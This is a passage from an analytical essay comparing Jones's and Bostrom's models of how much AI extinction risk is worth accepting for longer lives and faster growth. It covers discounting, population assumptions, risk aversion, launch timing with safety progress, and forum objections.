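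The 91.2% figure therefore depends on assumptions about extremely distant dates. Half of the welfare in the successful future lies more than about 1,400 years away, compared with about 46 years in the baseline. The figure also depends on how close r is to the value at which the sum becomes infinite. At γ = 2, the singularity cutoff with halved deaths is 52% if r is zero, 68% if r is −0.25% and 98% if r is −0.49% (calculations). The direction of the change is more informative than the number. Jones became more cautious about it. In his September 2023 draft, he concluded that low discounting could make "any existential risk other than sure disaster worth bearing", but in the November version he says only that it could justify large risks.

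### What the birth rate contributes

The population gap arises because Jones assumes a constant birth rate, so people who live twice as long have twice as many children, who also live longer and have more children.

Jones meets this concern with his example of fixed births, in which N people are born every year and each lives for exactly LE years at a constant utility, u(c). Without discounting, steady-state welfare is

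W = (1 − δ) · N · LE · u(c)

If AI doubles the length of life, the population eventually doubles and then stops growing. The planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%, since a 50% chance of twice the welfare is worth the same as the original welfare with certainty. The rule gives the same cutoff for a halved death rate at r = 0.

The September draft had a more concrete version, in which the world lasts 10,000 years and a million people are born each year. At a death rate of 1%, the population is 100 million, and at 0.5% it is eventually 200 million. Jones noted that the cutoff is not exactly 50%, because the population takes time to grow. The exact cutoff is 49.5% over 10,000 years, but it would be 39% if the world had only 500 years left, because most of the additional people would arrive too late to add much to the total (calculations).

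The example does show that a patient planner can accept a large risk without permanently faster population growth. It doesn't rescue the figure of 91%. Suppose B people are born each year whatever the AI does, and the planner discounts all welfare at the rate of pure time preference, ρ. Everyone alive now, and everyone born later, can then expect 1/(ρ + m) discounted years of life, counted from today or from birth. With an initial population of N₀, the total is

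(N₀ + B/ρ)/(ρ + m) discounted years

The number of people cancels when we compare the two futures, and the cutoff is

δ* = s · m₀/(m₀ + ρ)

This is the earlier rule with time preference, ρ, in place of the net discount rate, so the birth rate no longer appears in it. Time preference is negative only if the planner values later years more than earlier ones. Otherwise, the cutoff for health alone can't exceed the proportional cut in death rates, so halving them gives a cutoff of at most 50%.

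With a time preference of 1% and births at 1.45% of the population each year, the cutoff for halving the death rate is an extinction risk of 91%. If the number of births is fixed instead, the cutoff falls to 25%. Both calculations leave out consumption gains. The 66-percentage-point difference comes from valuing the descendants whom longer-lived people are assumed to have. A planner could reasonably care about those descendants, but their number depends on future decisions about having children, which medicine doesn't determine.

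### When additional people count for less

harsimony objects to the constant birth rate from the other side. An AI that could double lifespans would surely affect births as well, and might create digital people. The post therefore replaces the difference between the birth rate and the death rate with a single number, the rate of population growth, and lets AI change it directly.

If population growth rises from 1% to 2% a year, harsimony's version gives a cutoff of 52%, compared with 30% in the original model. This is close to the 53.0% that Jones's formula gives for abolishing ordinary deaths, because an extra percentage point of population growth has the same effect on the formula as a percentage point off the death rate. The tolerable risk rises in a straight line with population growth, and although the death rate can't fall below zero, the formula puts no limit on births. With enough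 growth, the planner would accept what harsimony calls "suicidal levels of risk".

To make the planner more careful, the post applies diminishing returns to the number of people, just as Jones applies them to consumption. If the value of a population rises with the logarithm of its size, the cutoff is 36%. This figure is hard to interpret because the logarithm depends on the unit used to count people, while the value of extinction is fixed at zero. harsimony's derivation sets the starting population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so today's population has the same value as extinction.

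With still stronger diminishing returns, the cutoff drops to 8% and stays there however fast the population grows. This is close to the 7.1% that Jones finds for a singularity without any health gain. Additional people then add almost nothing, so the lower death rate has little effect and the cutoff depends almost entirely on the gain in consumption.

This happens because longer lives matter in the working paper's model only by making the population larger. A planner who doubts that a larger population is better could still think that each person benefits from living longer. If the number of births is fixed, that benefit alone supports the 25% cutoff at a 1% discount rate.

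## What if AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old?

Bostrom considers a much larger health gain than Jones. If a successful AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, it would cut today's average rate by about 97%. In his simplest model, launching it would raise life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97%. Both authors use the same rule for health gains alone, but Jones's inputs give a cutoff of 25%.

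### The go/no-go model

In the go/no-go model, the only options are to launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Bostrom deliberately leaves "superintelligence" undefined, but he has in mind AI that could enormously speed up biology and medicine.

He gets the figure of 40 remaining years without superintelligence by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73, and rounding. For life after a successful launch, he starts from the yearly death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, which is about 0.05% to 0.08%. People who faced a rate of 0.07% at every age would live about 1,400 more years on average.

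If the launch kills everyone with probability x, expected remaining life is (1 − x) · 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years if

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

The figure is so high because the few survivors would live so long. Without superintelligence, a group of 100 people would have 4,000 years of life left between them. If only three survived the launch, those three would have 4,200 years between them (a calculation).

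The general version of the condition also allows life to get better. Bostrom gives each year of life a quality weight, q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. Expected quality-adjusted years are q₀/m₀ without superintelligence and (1 − x) · q₁/m₁ with it, so launching is better if

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀)

In the forum version of his paper, Bostrom reports these cutoffs for two lengths of life after a successful launch:

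| Remaining life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, AI adds only 20 years, perhaps because medicine still can't treat the underlying processes of aging. The death rate falls by a third, from 2.5% to 1.67%, and the cutoff for equal quality is also a third.

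The second row limits one of Bostrom's general claims. In the PDF of the working paper, he wrote that "it becomes clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while in the forum version he wrote "it becomes plausible". In both, he added that this holds even for people who are highly pessimistic about the risk. It does hold with a gain of 1,360 years. But if the gain is 20 years with no improvement in quality, someone who puts the risk at 50% should expect a launch to shorten the average remaining life from 40 years to 30 (a calculation). The more cautious wording fits the model better because the claim depends on a health gain that the model assumes.

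The exact figure of 1,400 years matters much less. Bostrom told a commenter that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He also considers it conservative, since superintelligence might prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. A life expectancy of 400 years would still give a cutoff of 90%, and 200 years would give 80%. The cutoff would drop to 50% if AI only doubled the remaining 40 years (calculations).

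### How much the quality weights add

Doubling the quality of life always halves the minimum chance of survival that makes a launch worthwhile. That chance falls from 2.9% to 1.4% in the first row of the table and from 66.7% to 33.3% in the second. The cutoff for extinction risk changes little in the first row because it is already close to 100%.

A better quality of life can therefore justify large risks without any medical progress. If the death rate stayed the same, the cutoff would be 50% if AI made life twice as good and 90% if it made life ten times as good (calculations). Bostrom uses the factors of 2 and 10 as illustrations, not estimates.

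Jones's utility function allows much less, because at a risk aversion of 2 its ceiling corresponds to a quality ratio of at most 1.17. By our calculation, that ratio alone would justify a risk of 14% if living standards stayed constant without AI. Someone who accepts Jones's ceiling should therefore use figures close to those in the equal-quality column, unless AI improves life in ways other than higher consumption.

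### Why Jones gets 25% and Bostrom gets 97%

Bostrom's simplest model has a discount rate of zero (r = 0), so the earlier rule for health gains alone, δ* = s · m₀/(m₀ + r), becomes δ* = s. The tolerable extinction risk then equals the proportional cut in the death rate, 1 − m₁/m₀, which matches Bostrom's own condition when the quality weights are equal.

The next table starts from Jones's inputs and changes them towards Bostrom's. It leaves out consumption gains, and all the cutoffs are calculations.

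| Inputs | Starting death rate | Cut in the death rate | Discount rate | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's | 1% | 50% | 1% | 25.0% |
| Higher starting death rate | 2.5% | 50% | 1% | 35.7% |
| Larger cut | 1% | 97.1% | 1% | 48.6% |
| No discounting | 1% | 50% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Larger cut and no discounting | 1% | 97.1% | 0% | 97.1% |
| Bostrom's | 2.5% | 97.1% | 0% | 97.1% |

The larger cut in death rates and the removal of discounting each roughly double Jones's cutoff for extinction risk, and together they raise it almost fourfold. Without discounting, the higher starting death rate does not raise the cutoff any further.

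The authors' different cutoffs for health depend more on how much they expect medicine to improve and how they weigh distant years than on whose lives they count. Leaving out future people doesn't explain the gap, because the fixed-births version of the rule also holds for a planner who counts later generations and discounts the future even slightly.

### Discounting the extra centuries

Most of the 1,400 years are so far away that even a low discount rate removes much of their value. Bostrom calls pure time preference of 1.5% a year low, 3% medium and 5% high. He applies these rates to the question of when to launch, but they can also go into the go/no-go model:

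- At 1.5%, life without superintelligence is worth 1/0.04, or 25 discounted years, and life after a successful launch is worth 1/0.0157, or 63.6. The cutoff is 1 − 25/63.6 = 60.7%.
- At 3%, the two totals are 18.2 and 32.6 discounted years, and the cutoff is 44.2%.
- At 5%, they are 13.3 and 19.7, and the cutoff is 32.4%.

Bostrom's tables of launch dates agree with these calculated figures. In the rows where waiting doesn't make AI safer, the only sensible choices are to launch immediately or never. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the best choice is to launch if the risk is 50% and never to launch if it is 80%. At a discount rate of 3%, the best choice is to launch if the risk is 20% and never to launch if it is 50%. At each discount rate, the calculated cutoff lies between the two risk levels.

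At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth less than twice as much as one of 40 years, and an unlimited lifespan would raise the cutoff only from 44.2% to 45.5%. A commenter on the forum version suspected that the figure of 1,400 years predetermined the results, since a million or a billion years would favour immediate launch in nearly every case. Bostrom replied that this isn't so in his fuller models, which include discounting. The small rise in the cutoff supports his reply for the go/no-go choice.

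### When extra years are worth less than earlier ones

Without discounting, a 1,400-year life is 35 times as valuable as a 40-year life in the model. But Bostrom thinks most people would value ten more years more highly if they otherwise had 30 years left than if they had 1,390. He also thinks few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, although a planner who doesn't discount would be indifferent to it.

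To represent this reluctance, he applies a utility function to each person's total of expected years, X, after adjusting the years for discounting and quality:

u(X) = X^(1−k)/(1−k)

The curvature, k, sets how quickly additional years lose value. (Bostrom writes it as γ, but it is separate from Jones's γ, which describes the value of extra consumption.) Discounting reduces the value of a year because it comes later, whereas curvature reduces it because the person already has many others. If X₀ is the total without superintelligence and X₁ the total after success, the cutoff becomes

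δ* = 1 − (X₀/X₁)^(1−k)

Bostrom uses a curvature (k) of 0.26, which he considers typical of estimates in health economics. In most of those estimates, the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85, so k lies between 0.15 and 0.35. Nobody has lived for centuries, so applying the same power to a 1,400-year life is an extrapolation.

At a curvature of 0.26, doubling a person's remaining years makes those years worth 67% more in total. The person would accept a 40% risk of immediate death in exchange for the doubling, but would accept a 50% risk only if it made their remaining years at least 2.6 times as long (calculations).

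The table shows how discounting, quality and curvature combine if success brings a life expectancy of 1,400 years. All figures are calculations except those in the first row without curvature.

| Discount rate | Same quality, no curvature | Same quality, curvature 0.26 | Twice the quality, no curvature | Twice the quality, curvature 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 92.8% | 98.6% | 95.7% |
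| 1.5% | 60.7% | 49.9% | 80.4% | 70.0% |
| 3% | 44.2% | 35.0% | 72.1% | 61.1% |
| 5% | 32.4% | 25.1% | 66.2% | 55.2% |

Curvature alone lowers the 97.1% cutoff by only about four percentage points, because the extra life is so long that it is still worth a great deal even if each added year counts for less. Discounting makes the gain smaller, and curvature then lowers the cutoff by another 7 to 11 points. At a 5% discount rate with no improvement in quality, the cutoff is almost exactly the same as the 25% that Jones's inputs give for a halved death rate.

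In most of his later calculations, Bostrom assumes a 3% discount rate, a doubling of quality and a curvature of 0.26. Those assumptions give a go/no-go cutoff of 61%, which represents his fuller view better than 97% does. Without the doubling of quality, the cutoff would be 35%. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change his results, and the table supports this for curvature within the estimated range.

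A different utility function would make a larger difference. The power function has no ceiling, so a long enough life can still justify almost any risk if the planner doesn't discount. As a check, Bostrom also tries an exponential function, which does have a ceiling:

u(X) = (1 − e^(−κX))/κ

Bostrom sets κ at about 0.004. Without discounting, this lowers the cutoff from 97.1% to 85.2%, where it would remain even if people never died (calculations). A ceiling on the value of extra years thus limits the tolerable risk, just as Jones's ceiling limits the value of extra consumption. At a 3% discount rate with doubled quality, however, the exponential function gives a higher cutoff than the power function, 69% compared with 61%. Bostrom prefers the power function because it usually fits the survey evidence better.

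A more extreme position, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, is that people gain little from living much beyond about 70. If years after 70 counted for nothing, a 30-year-old could gain only the years up to 70, and the cutoff without discounting would fall from 97% to 36%. Even 36% is too high, because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, at which only 37% of 30-year-olds would reach 70, far fewer than in reality (calculations).

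Bostrom rejects the full-cup view. He argues that people confuse old age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that now come with it, and that a successful AI might remove these problems. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

That study is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but it is also a reason for caution about the quality weights. Someone who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health values a healthy year at no more than 12/11, or about 1.09, times a year in their present condition. For most of these patients, then, restoring health would raise the value of a year by about 9% at most. AI would have to improve life in many other ways to make a year 2 or 10 times as valuable.

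### The dispute over the 97% figure

Bostrom notes that the probability of extinction can also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400-year lives for the remaining 3%. A commenter on the forum version objected to the 97% figure because they expected most people to find the second option morally reprehensible.

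The commenter then argued that the gamble on extinction is worse than the certain killing. If 3% of people are sure to survive, they can have children and continue much of what humanity values, whereas the gamble will probably leave nobody alive. Anyone who rejects the certain killing and cares even slightly about future generations should therefore reject the gamble too. The commenter thought the deal would still be unacceptable if the survivors were chosen by lottery or families were kept together.

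Under the stated assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%. Bostrom replied that this doesn't show that a 97% risk is "acceptable", and that saying so could be highly misleading. The model leaves out how gains and losses are distributed and the diminishing value of extra years, so he goes on to build fuller models. He added that even these don't by themselves support any particular policy.

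He also questioned the comparison, because killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if both have the same expected results. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance beforehand but leaves some people dead and others with more than a thousand years to live. People who care about equal outcomes could object to that inequality, which doesn't arise if everyone lives or dies together.

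Bostrom's reply is right about what the inequality proves, but his wording encouraged the misunderstanding. He captioned the tables that contain these cutoffs "Acceptable AI-risk", and his abstract describes even high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting".

The commenter answered that the objection applies equally to the fuller models, only with a lower percentage. This seems correct for discounting and curvature. Each person faces the same chances of death and long life whether the launch has a 61% chance of killing everyone or is certain to kill a randomly chosen 61% of people. A model based only on each person's prospects gives both cases the same value, however it values additional years. The values could differ only if the model also gave weight to equality, to the difference between killing and allowing a risk, or to the survival of humanity.

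Another commenter pointed out that a failed launch might leave people in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. The model gives failure a value of zero, the same as immediate death. If every failure were instead as bad as a 1,400-year life is good, the cutoff without discounting would fall from 97.1% to 48.6%, calculated as (1,400 − 40)/(1,400 + 1,400).

Bostrom suggests that the cutoff for misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI that pursues goals people don't want, could be higher still, plausibly as high as 100%, because such an AI might not kill everyone. But a higher cutoff follows only if the survivors gain much longer or better lives. If a misaligned AI killed half of humanity and left the rest with their current death rate, the average remaining life would halve, from 40 years to 20, and launching it would be a clear loss.

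## What if the health gains come late, or would come without the AI?

The cutoffs so far depend on three assumptions: the death rate falls on the day society adopts the AI, it would never fall without the AI, and society must decide at once. Relaxing any of them lowers the tolerable risk, and letting society wait for safer AI can lower it most.

### Risk now, cures later

Suppose everyone faces the extinction risk when society adopts the AI, but the death rate falls from m₀ to m₁ only T years later. Consumption stays the same throughout. At the start, a year of life T years away has a weight of w = e^(−(r+m₀)T), because the planner discounts it and the person may die first. If the AI succeeds, the expected number of discounted years is

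(1 − w)/(r + m₀) + w/(r + m₁)

With r and m₀ both at 1% and a delay of 20 years, w is 0.67. If the AI halves the death rate after that delay, the total is 0.33 × 50 + 0.67 × 66.7, or 61.2 discounted years, compared with 50 without the AI. The cutoff is then 1 − 50/61.2 = 18.3%, down from 25% with no delay.

The table gives the cutoffs for other delays. The last column uses Jones's full formula with γ at 2 and assumes that 10% growth starts immediately even though the health gain comes late. All figures are calculations except Jones's 29.0%.

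| Delay before deaths fall | Death rate halved, health alone | No ordinary deaths, health alone | Death rate halved and 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| 10 years | 21.4% | 45.0% | 25.6% |
| 20 years | 18.3% | 40.1% | 22.6% |
| 50 years | 10.9% | 26.9% | 15.5% |

A delay of a decade or two therefore lowers the tolerable risk modestly, and a delay of 50 years cuts it by about half. The last column can't fall below 4.9%, Jones's cutoff for growth alone, however long the delay.

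With Bostrom's inputs, the effect of a delay depends almost entirely on discounting. If the planner doesn't discount, waiting 50 years for the 1,400-year lifespan lowers the cutoff only from 97.1% to 90.7%. At a death rate of 2.5%, 29% of the people now alive would survive those 50 years, and each would gain so much that the total would still be very large. At a discount rate of 3%, the same delay lowers the cutoff from 44.2% to 4.8% (calculations).

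### Choosing when to launch

A planner who can wait may also be able to reduce the risk before running it. Bostrom models this by letting the planner choose a launch date, t. The chance of catastrophe would be p₀ if the launch happened today, and it falls by a fixed proportion every year as safety work advances. A safety progress rate of 10% a year corresponds to a continuous rate, λ, of −ln(0.9), or 0.105. (Bostrom writes this rate as r, which here already stands for the net discount rate.) A person's expected remaining years are

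E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−λt)) · 1/m₁

The first term is the time that the person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies three things: the chance of being alive at the launch, the chance that the launch succeeds, and life expectancy after success. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the best launch date:

t* = (1/λ) · ln[p₀(m₀ + λ)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today. Immediate launch is therefore best only if

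p₀ ≤ (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ) = s · m₀/(m₀ + λ)

We call the right-hand side the launch threshold. A planner who faces a higher risk waits until safety work lowers it to the threshold, then launches. The formula is the same as the rule for health gains alone, except that the rate of safety progress replaces the discount rate.

With 10% safety progress a year and a lifespan of 1,400 years after success, the threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. If AI only halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the threshold is 0.0125/0.1304, or 9.6%. At an initial risk of 20%, the best delay is about eight months with the 1,400-year lifespan and seven years with the halved death rate. The eight-month figure matches Bostrom's table, and the seven-year figure is calculated here.

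The difference comes from what a person gains and loses by waiting one more year. At a risk of 20%, a year of safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. If success brings 1,400 years of life, that reduction adds about 29.5 expected years, and living through the year of waiting brings the gain to 30.5. The person also has a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that has an 80% chance of bringing those 1,400 years, which is a loss of 28 expected years, so waiting is only just worthwhile.

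If success brings 80 years instead, waiting a year gains 2.7 years (1.7 from the added safety and 1 from the year itself) and loses 1.6. The planner then has a clear reason to wait, partly because an ordinary year is no longer trivial compared with what AI offers (calculations).

The next table shows how the threshold changes with the rate of safety progress. The figures are calculations, except for the 97.1% and 33.3% in the first row.

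| Safety progress per year | 1,400 years after success | 80 years (death rate halved) | 60 years (death rate cut by a third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 1% | 69.3% | 35.7% | 23.8% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.7% | 1.2% |

The first row is the now-or-never choice, so Bostrom's 97% cutoff is the special case in which waiting never makes AI safer. With even 10% safety progress a year, the same person with the same hopes for medicine would refuse to launch today at a 20% risk. An unlimited lifespan would raise the 18.6% threshold only to 19.2%.

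The threshold is still proportional to the cut in the death rate, so halving the death rate instead of cutting it by 97% always lowers the threshold by nearly half. Where both planners would wait, the one who expects the smaller health gain waits 66 years longer at 1% safety progress, 6.3 years longer at 10%, and one year longer at 50% (calculations).

Bostrom finds that the longest waits come when progress is slow but not negligible. Very fast progress soon makes the risk small, while very slow progress reduces it too little to justify the deaths during the wait. One table cell illustrating this pattern, for an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, wrongly gives a delay of 14.3 years. A reader who recoded the model reported 31.4 years in a comment on the forum version, and the formula confirms that figure.

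The same reader asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and 10% annual safety progress, the delay rises from eight months to 11 years. The calculated risk is 18.6% at the earlier launch date and about 6% at the later one. Life expectancy changes little between these dates, so a modest concern for anything besides one's own lifespan can move the launch by a decade.

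Mistakes about the health gain also reduce the life expectancy of people alive now by fairly little. If the planner waits seven years because it expects AI to halve the death rate, and AI instead brings the 1,400-year lifespan, average life expectancy is about 5% lower than with the best launch date. If the planner expects the 1,400-year lifespan and launches after eight months, and AI only halves the death rate, the loss is about 4%, but humanity has run nearly twice the extinction risk that the true health gain would justify (calculations).

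### Discounting and better lives

Pure time preference, ρ, adds one more term to the threshold:

s · m₀/(m₀ + ρ + λ)

With safety progress of 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lowers the threshold from 18.6% to 15.1% for the 1,400-year lifespan, and from 9.6% to 7.8% for a halved death rate. If the initial risk is 20%, the best delays are then 2.6 and 8.9 years, respectively. With Jones's inputs of 1% for both the death rate and the net discount rate, the threshold for a halved death rate is 4.0%, compared with 25% in the now-or-never choice. These figures are calculations, and only the 2.6 years also appears in Bostrom's table.

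In Bostrom's model, better lives after the launch raise the threshold, but only up to a limit. However good life becomes, immediate launch is best only if the risk is below

(m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + λ)

With 10% safety progress, this limit is 19.2% without discounting and 34.3% at a discount rate of 3% (calculations). When the possible gain is very large, a planner mainly wants to maximise the chance of getting it. Waiting helps as long as safety work reduces the risk by more than ordinary deaths and discounting reduce the value of the gain.

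Discounting can therefore delay the launch or bring it forward. If AI only lengthens life, most of its benefit lies in the distant future, so an impatient planner is less willing to risk the near future for it. If AI also makes life much better, the benefit starts at the launch, and an impatient planner wants it sooner. Bostrom's tables show both effects at an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year. If quality of life stays the same, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7.

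Under Bostrom's usual assumptions (3% discounting, doubled quality of life and a curvature of 0.26), the highest acceptable risk is 61% if the planner must launch now or never. If the planner can wait and safety improves by 10% a year, the risk at the best launch date is between 18% and 22% for every initial risk of 20% or more in his table.

### Pauses in Jones's framework

Houlden added the option of a pause to a version of Jones's first model. He assumes 30% growth with AI, 2% growth without it, and a 1% extinction risk for each year the AI runs. A pause can reduce that risk. A six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9% raises welfare only if extra consumption loses value slowly and either the planner discounts the future little or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%. If these conditions aren't met, it lowers welfare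 slightly because the faster growth starts later.

Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. His original table gave a zero pause for many inputs, and he concluded that pausing required fast safety progress together with either a low discount rate or slowly diminishing returns to consumption. In August 2025 he added a correction explaining that the code had found local optima, which are better than nearby choices but not necessarily best overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the table had missed, so its zeros are unreliable. He also warns that a pause won't make AI safer unless people invest in safety work during it.

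Neither the original pause calculations nor the correction varies the death rate. In both, growth is the only benefit a pause postpones, so we can't tell from the results how expected health gains would affect the best length of a pause.

We can get a rough answer from Jones's one-time gamble by letting its risk fall by 10% a year. At γ = 2, successful AI with 10% growth and a halved death rate is worth 458.0 units of welfare. If the risk is p, waiting one more year gains 6 units from the year itself and 0.105 · p · 458 from greater safety. It loses 0.02 · (1 − p) · 458 through discounting and deaths, less 0.17 · (1 − p) because people would be 2% richer at the launch. The gains and losses are equal at p = 5.2%.

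By the same steps, the chance to wait lowers Jones's cutoff from 4.9% to 1.6% for an AI that only raises growth, compared with a drop from 29.0% to 5.2% for one that also cuts death rates (calculations). An expected health gain still roughly triples the highest risk at which the planner would launch immediately, so including one in Houlden's model would probably shorten the pauses.

### If medicine would improve anyway

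Suppose that ordinary medical progress would lower Jones's 1% death rate to 0.75% without AI, while AI would still lower it to 0.5%. AI then deserves credit only for the second quarter of a percentage point, and the cutoff for health alone is

(0.0075 − 0.005)/(0.01 + 0.0075) = 14.3%

That is little more than half of the original 25%, although the death rate with AI hasn't changed. If AI instead halved whatever rate medicine had already reached, the death rate would fall to 0.375% and the cutoff would be 21.4% (calculations). The modeller therefore needs to decide whether AI and other medical research would prevent the same deaths or different ones.

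AI might also merely bring forward an improvement that other research would achieve later. If medicine would reach the same death rate without AI after D years, the cutoff for health alone becomes

δ* = δ₀ · (1 − e^(−(r+m₀)D))

where δ₀ is the cutoff if medicine never catches up. The table applies this formula to both authors' inputs (all figures in the first three rows are calculations).

| Years until medicine without AI catches up | Jones's halving, r = 1% | Bostrom's 1,400 years, no discounting | Bostrom's 1,400 years, 3% discounting |
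|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.2% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 50 | 15.8% | 69.3% | 41.3% |
| 100 | 21.6% | 89.2% | 44.0% |
| Never | 25.0% | 97.1% | 44.2% |

The 97% cutoff depends heavily on whether AI is the only way to get the extra centuries of life. If other research would make the same gains within 20 years, the main benefit of launching now is to save the 39% of people who would die in the meantime. At a discount rate of 3%, equally good medicine arriving 50 years from now makes little difference to the cutoff, because the planner gives such distant benefits little weight whatever their source.

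### When death rates change before the launch

Bostrom examines a related case, in which the death rate changes once the system exists but before anyone launches it. He uses a more detailed model of safety progress, assuming that once researchers have the actual system to study, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year. Progress then slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year after that.

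The next table shows his best pauses for a system that is available immediately and improves at 5% a year in the five-year stage. The discount rate is 3% except in the fourth column.

| Initial risk | Death rate unchanged | Death rate falls to the 1,400-year level | The same fall, with 1.5% discounting | Death rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 2.9 months |
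| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years | 5.0 years |

Many of the pauses last exactly 1.3 or 6.3 years because safety progress slows down at those points. Bostrom concludes that a collapse in the death rate makes the best pause longer, "but not dramatically so", and attributes this to the early safety gains and the 3% discount rate. That description fits lower initial risks better than higher ones, since the pause nearly triples at an initial risk of 80%. It also fits better if safety researchers have had more time beforehand. With 20 years of progress at 10% a year before the system exists, the best pause never exceeds 1.3 years at the 3% discount rate, even after the death rate collapses.

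This result also depends heavily on the assumption that life's quality doubles. When the death rate before the launch has already fallen to the level that AI would bring, AI offers no health gain, and the planner launches only because life afterwards is twice as good. Without that improvement, m₀ would equal m₁, the launch threshold would be zero, and the planner would never launch (a calculation). Bostrom acknowledges that launching could still be best if people stopped dying altogether, provided that AI improves the quality of life, the planner discounts the future, and safety work continues to make appreciable progress.

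He doesn't expect death rates to fall much at that stage. New treatments must pass lengthy clinical trials and then reach large numbers of people. Most deaths come from aging and disease, and other applications of AI would do little to prevent those quickly. He thinks a sudden change is more likely to be for the worse, since systems just short of full capability might help people make biological weapons, or might raise international tensions enough to start a major war.

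The model lowers the death rate on the day of a successful launch. Superintelligence might shorten the research, but people would still need to test, manufacture and distribute the treatments. This delay matters little in the simple timing model. With 10% safety progress, a ten-year lag between the launch and the cures lowers the threshold from 18.6% to 18.5% for the 1,400-year lifespan, and from 9.6% to 8.4% for a halved death rate (calculations).

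An expected medical breakthrough could justify a longer wait before launching superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to launch in 50 years, because most of them could expect to still be alive. Their risk of dying during the wait would be equivalent to less than ten years at current death rates. The first five years would count in full, and the other 45, at a tenth of the current rate, would add the equivalent of 4.5.

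### How likely is life extension without superintelligence?

On the forum version of the paper, the commenter DaystarEld objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom models safety progress in several stages and eight scenarios, but treats longer lives without superintelligence as a sensitivity check. DaystarEld argued that Bostrom's main tables therefore assume almost no chance of a breakthrough, even though Bostrom admits that a breakthrough could postpone the best launch date considerably. An analysis on behalf of people alive today should ask how likely death rates are to fall substantially over the next 20 to 40 years.

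Another commenter suggested cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed in reply that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would lengthen the best timeline. But he noted that very few people choose cryonics, that longevity research has advanced slowly, and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people to change global death rates. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he took as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. He gave no probabilities, and DaystarEld asked for a numerical forecast.

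The timing model can show how much such a forecast would matter. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that medicine, without superintelligence, gives everyone the 1,400-year lifespan. That amounts to a chance of about 45% within 30 years. If this yearly chance is h, and the planner doesn't discount, the launch threshold becomes

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ + h)

The chance of a breakthrough enters the formula just as safety progress does, because both give people who wait another way to avoid the gamble's worst outcome. If AI never gets safer, a 2% yearly chance of a breakthrough lowers the cutoff from 97.1% to 54.0%. If safety improves by 10% a year, the same chance lowers the cutoff only from 18.6% to 16.2%, and the best delay at an initial risk of 20% rises from eight months to two years (calculations).

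DaystarEld's objection is therefore strongest against the now-or-never result. It is weaker when safety work is advancing quickly, because the planner already has a good reason to wait. The breakthrough matters more when safety progress is only 1% a year. In a calculation with that rate and an initial risk of 50%, a planner who ignored the breakthrough would launch immediately, while one who gave it a 2% yearly chance would wait about 12 years.

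## What does a single death rate for all ages leave out?

Jones and Bostrom both give everyone the same yearly chance of dying, whatever their age. In reality the chance rises steeply through adult life, which changes the effect of halving it and how much people lose by waiting. It also puts the interests of the young and the old in conflict.

### Halving a death rate that rises with age

From about age 30, the yearly chance of dying rises by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. *How old are you, really?* (Spiegelhalter, 2016) reports an increase of about 10% a year in England and Wales, so the chance doubles roughly every seven years. *Hacking Aging*, an article on extending human life, gives a doubling time of about eight years.

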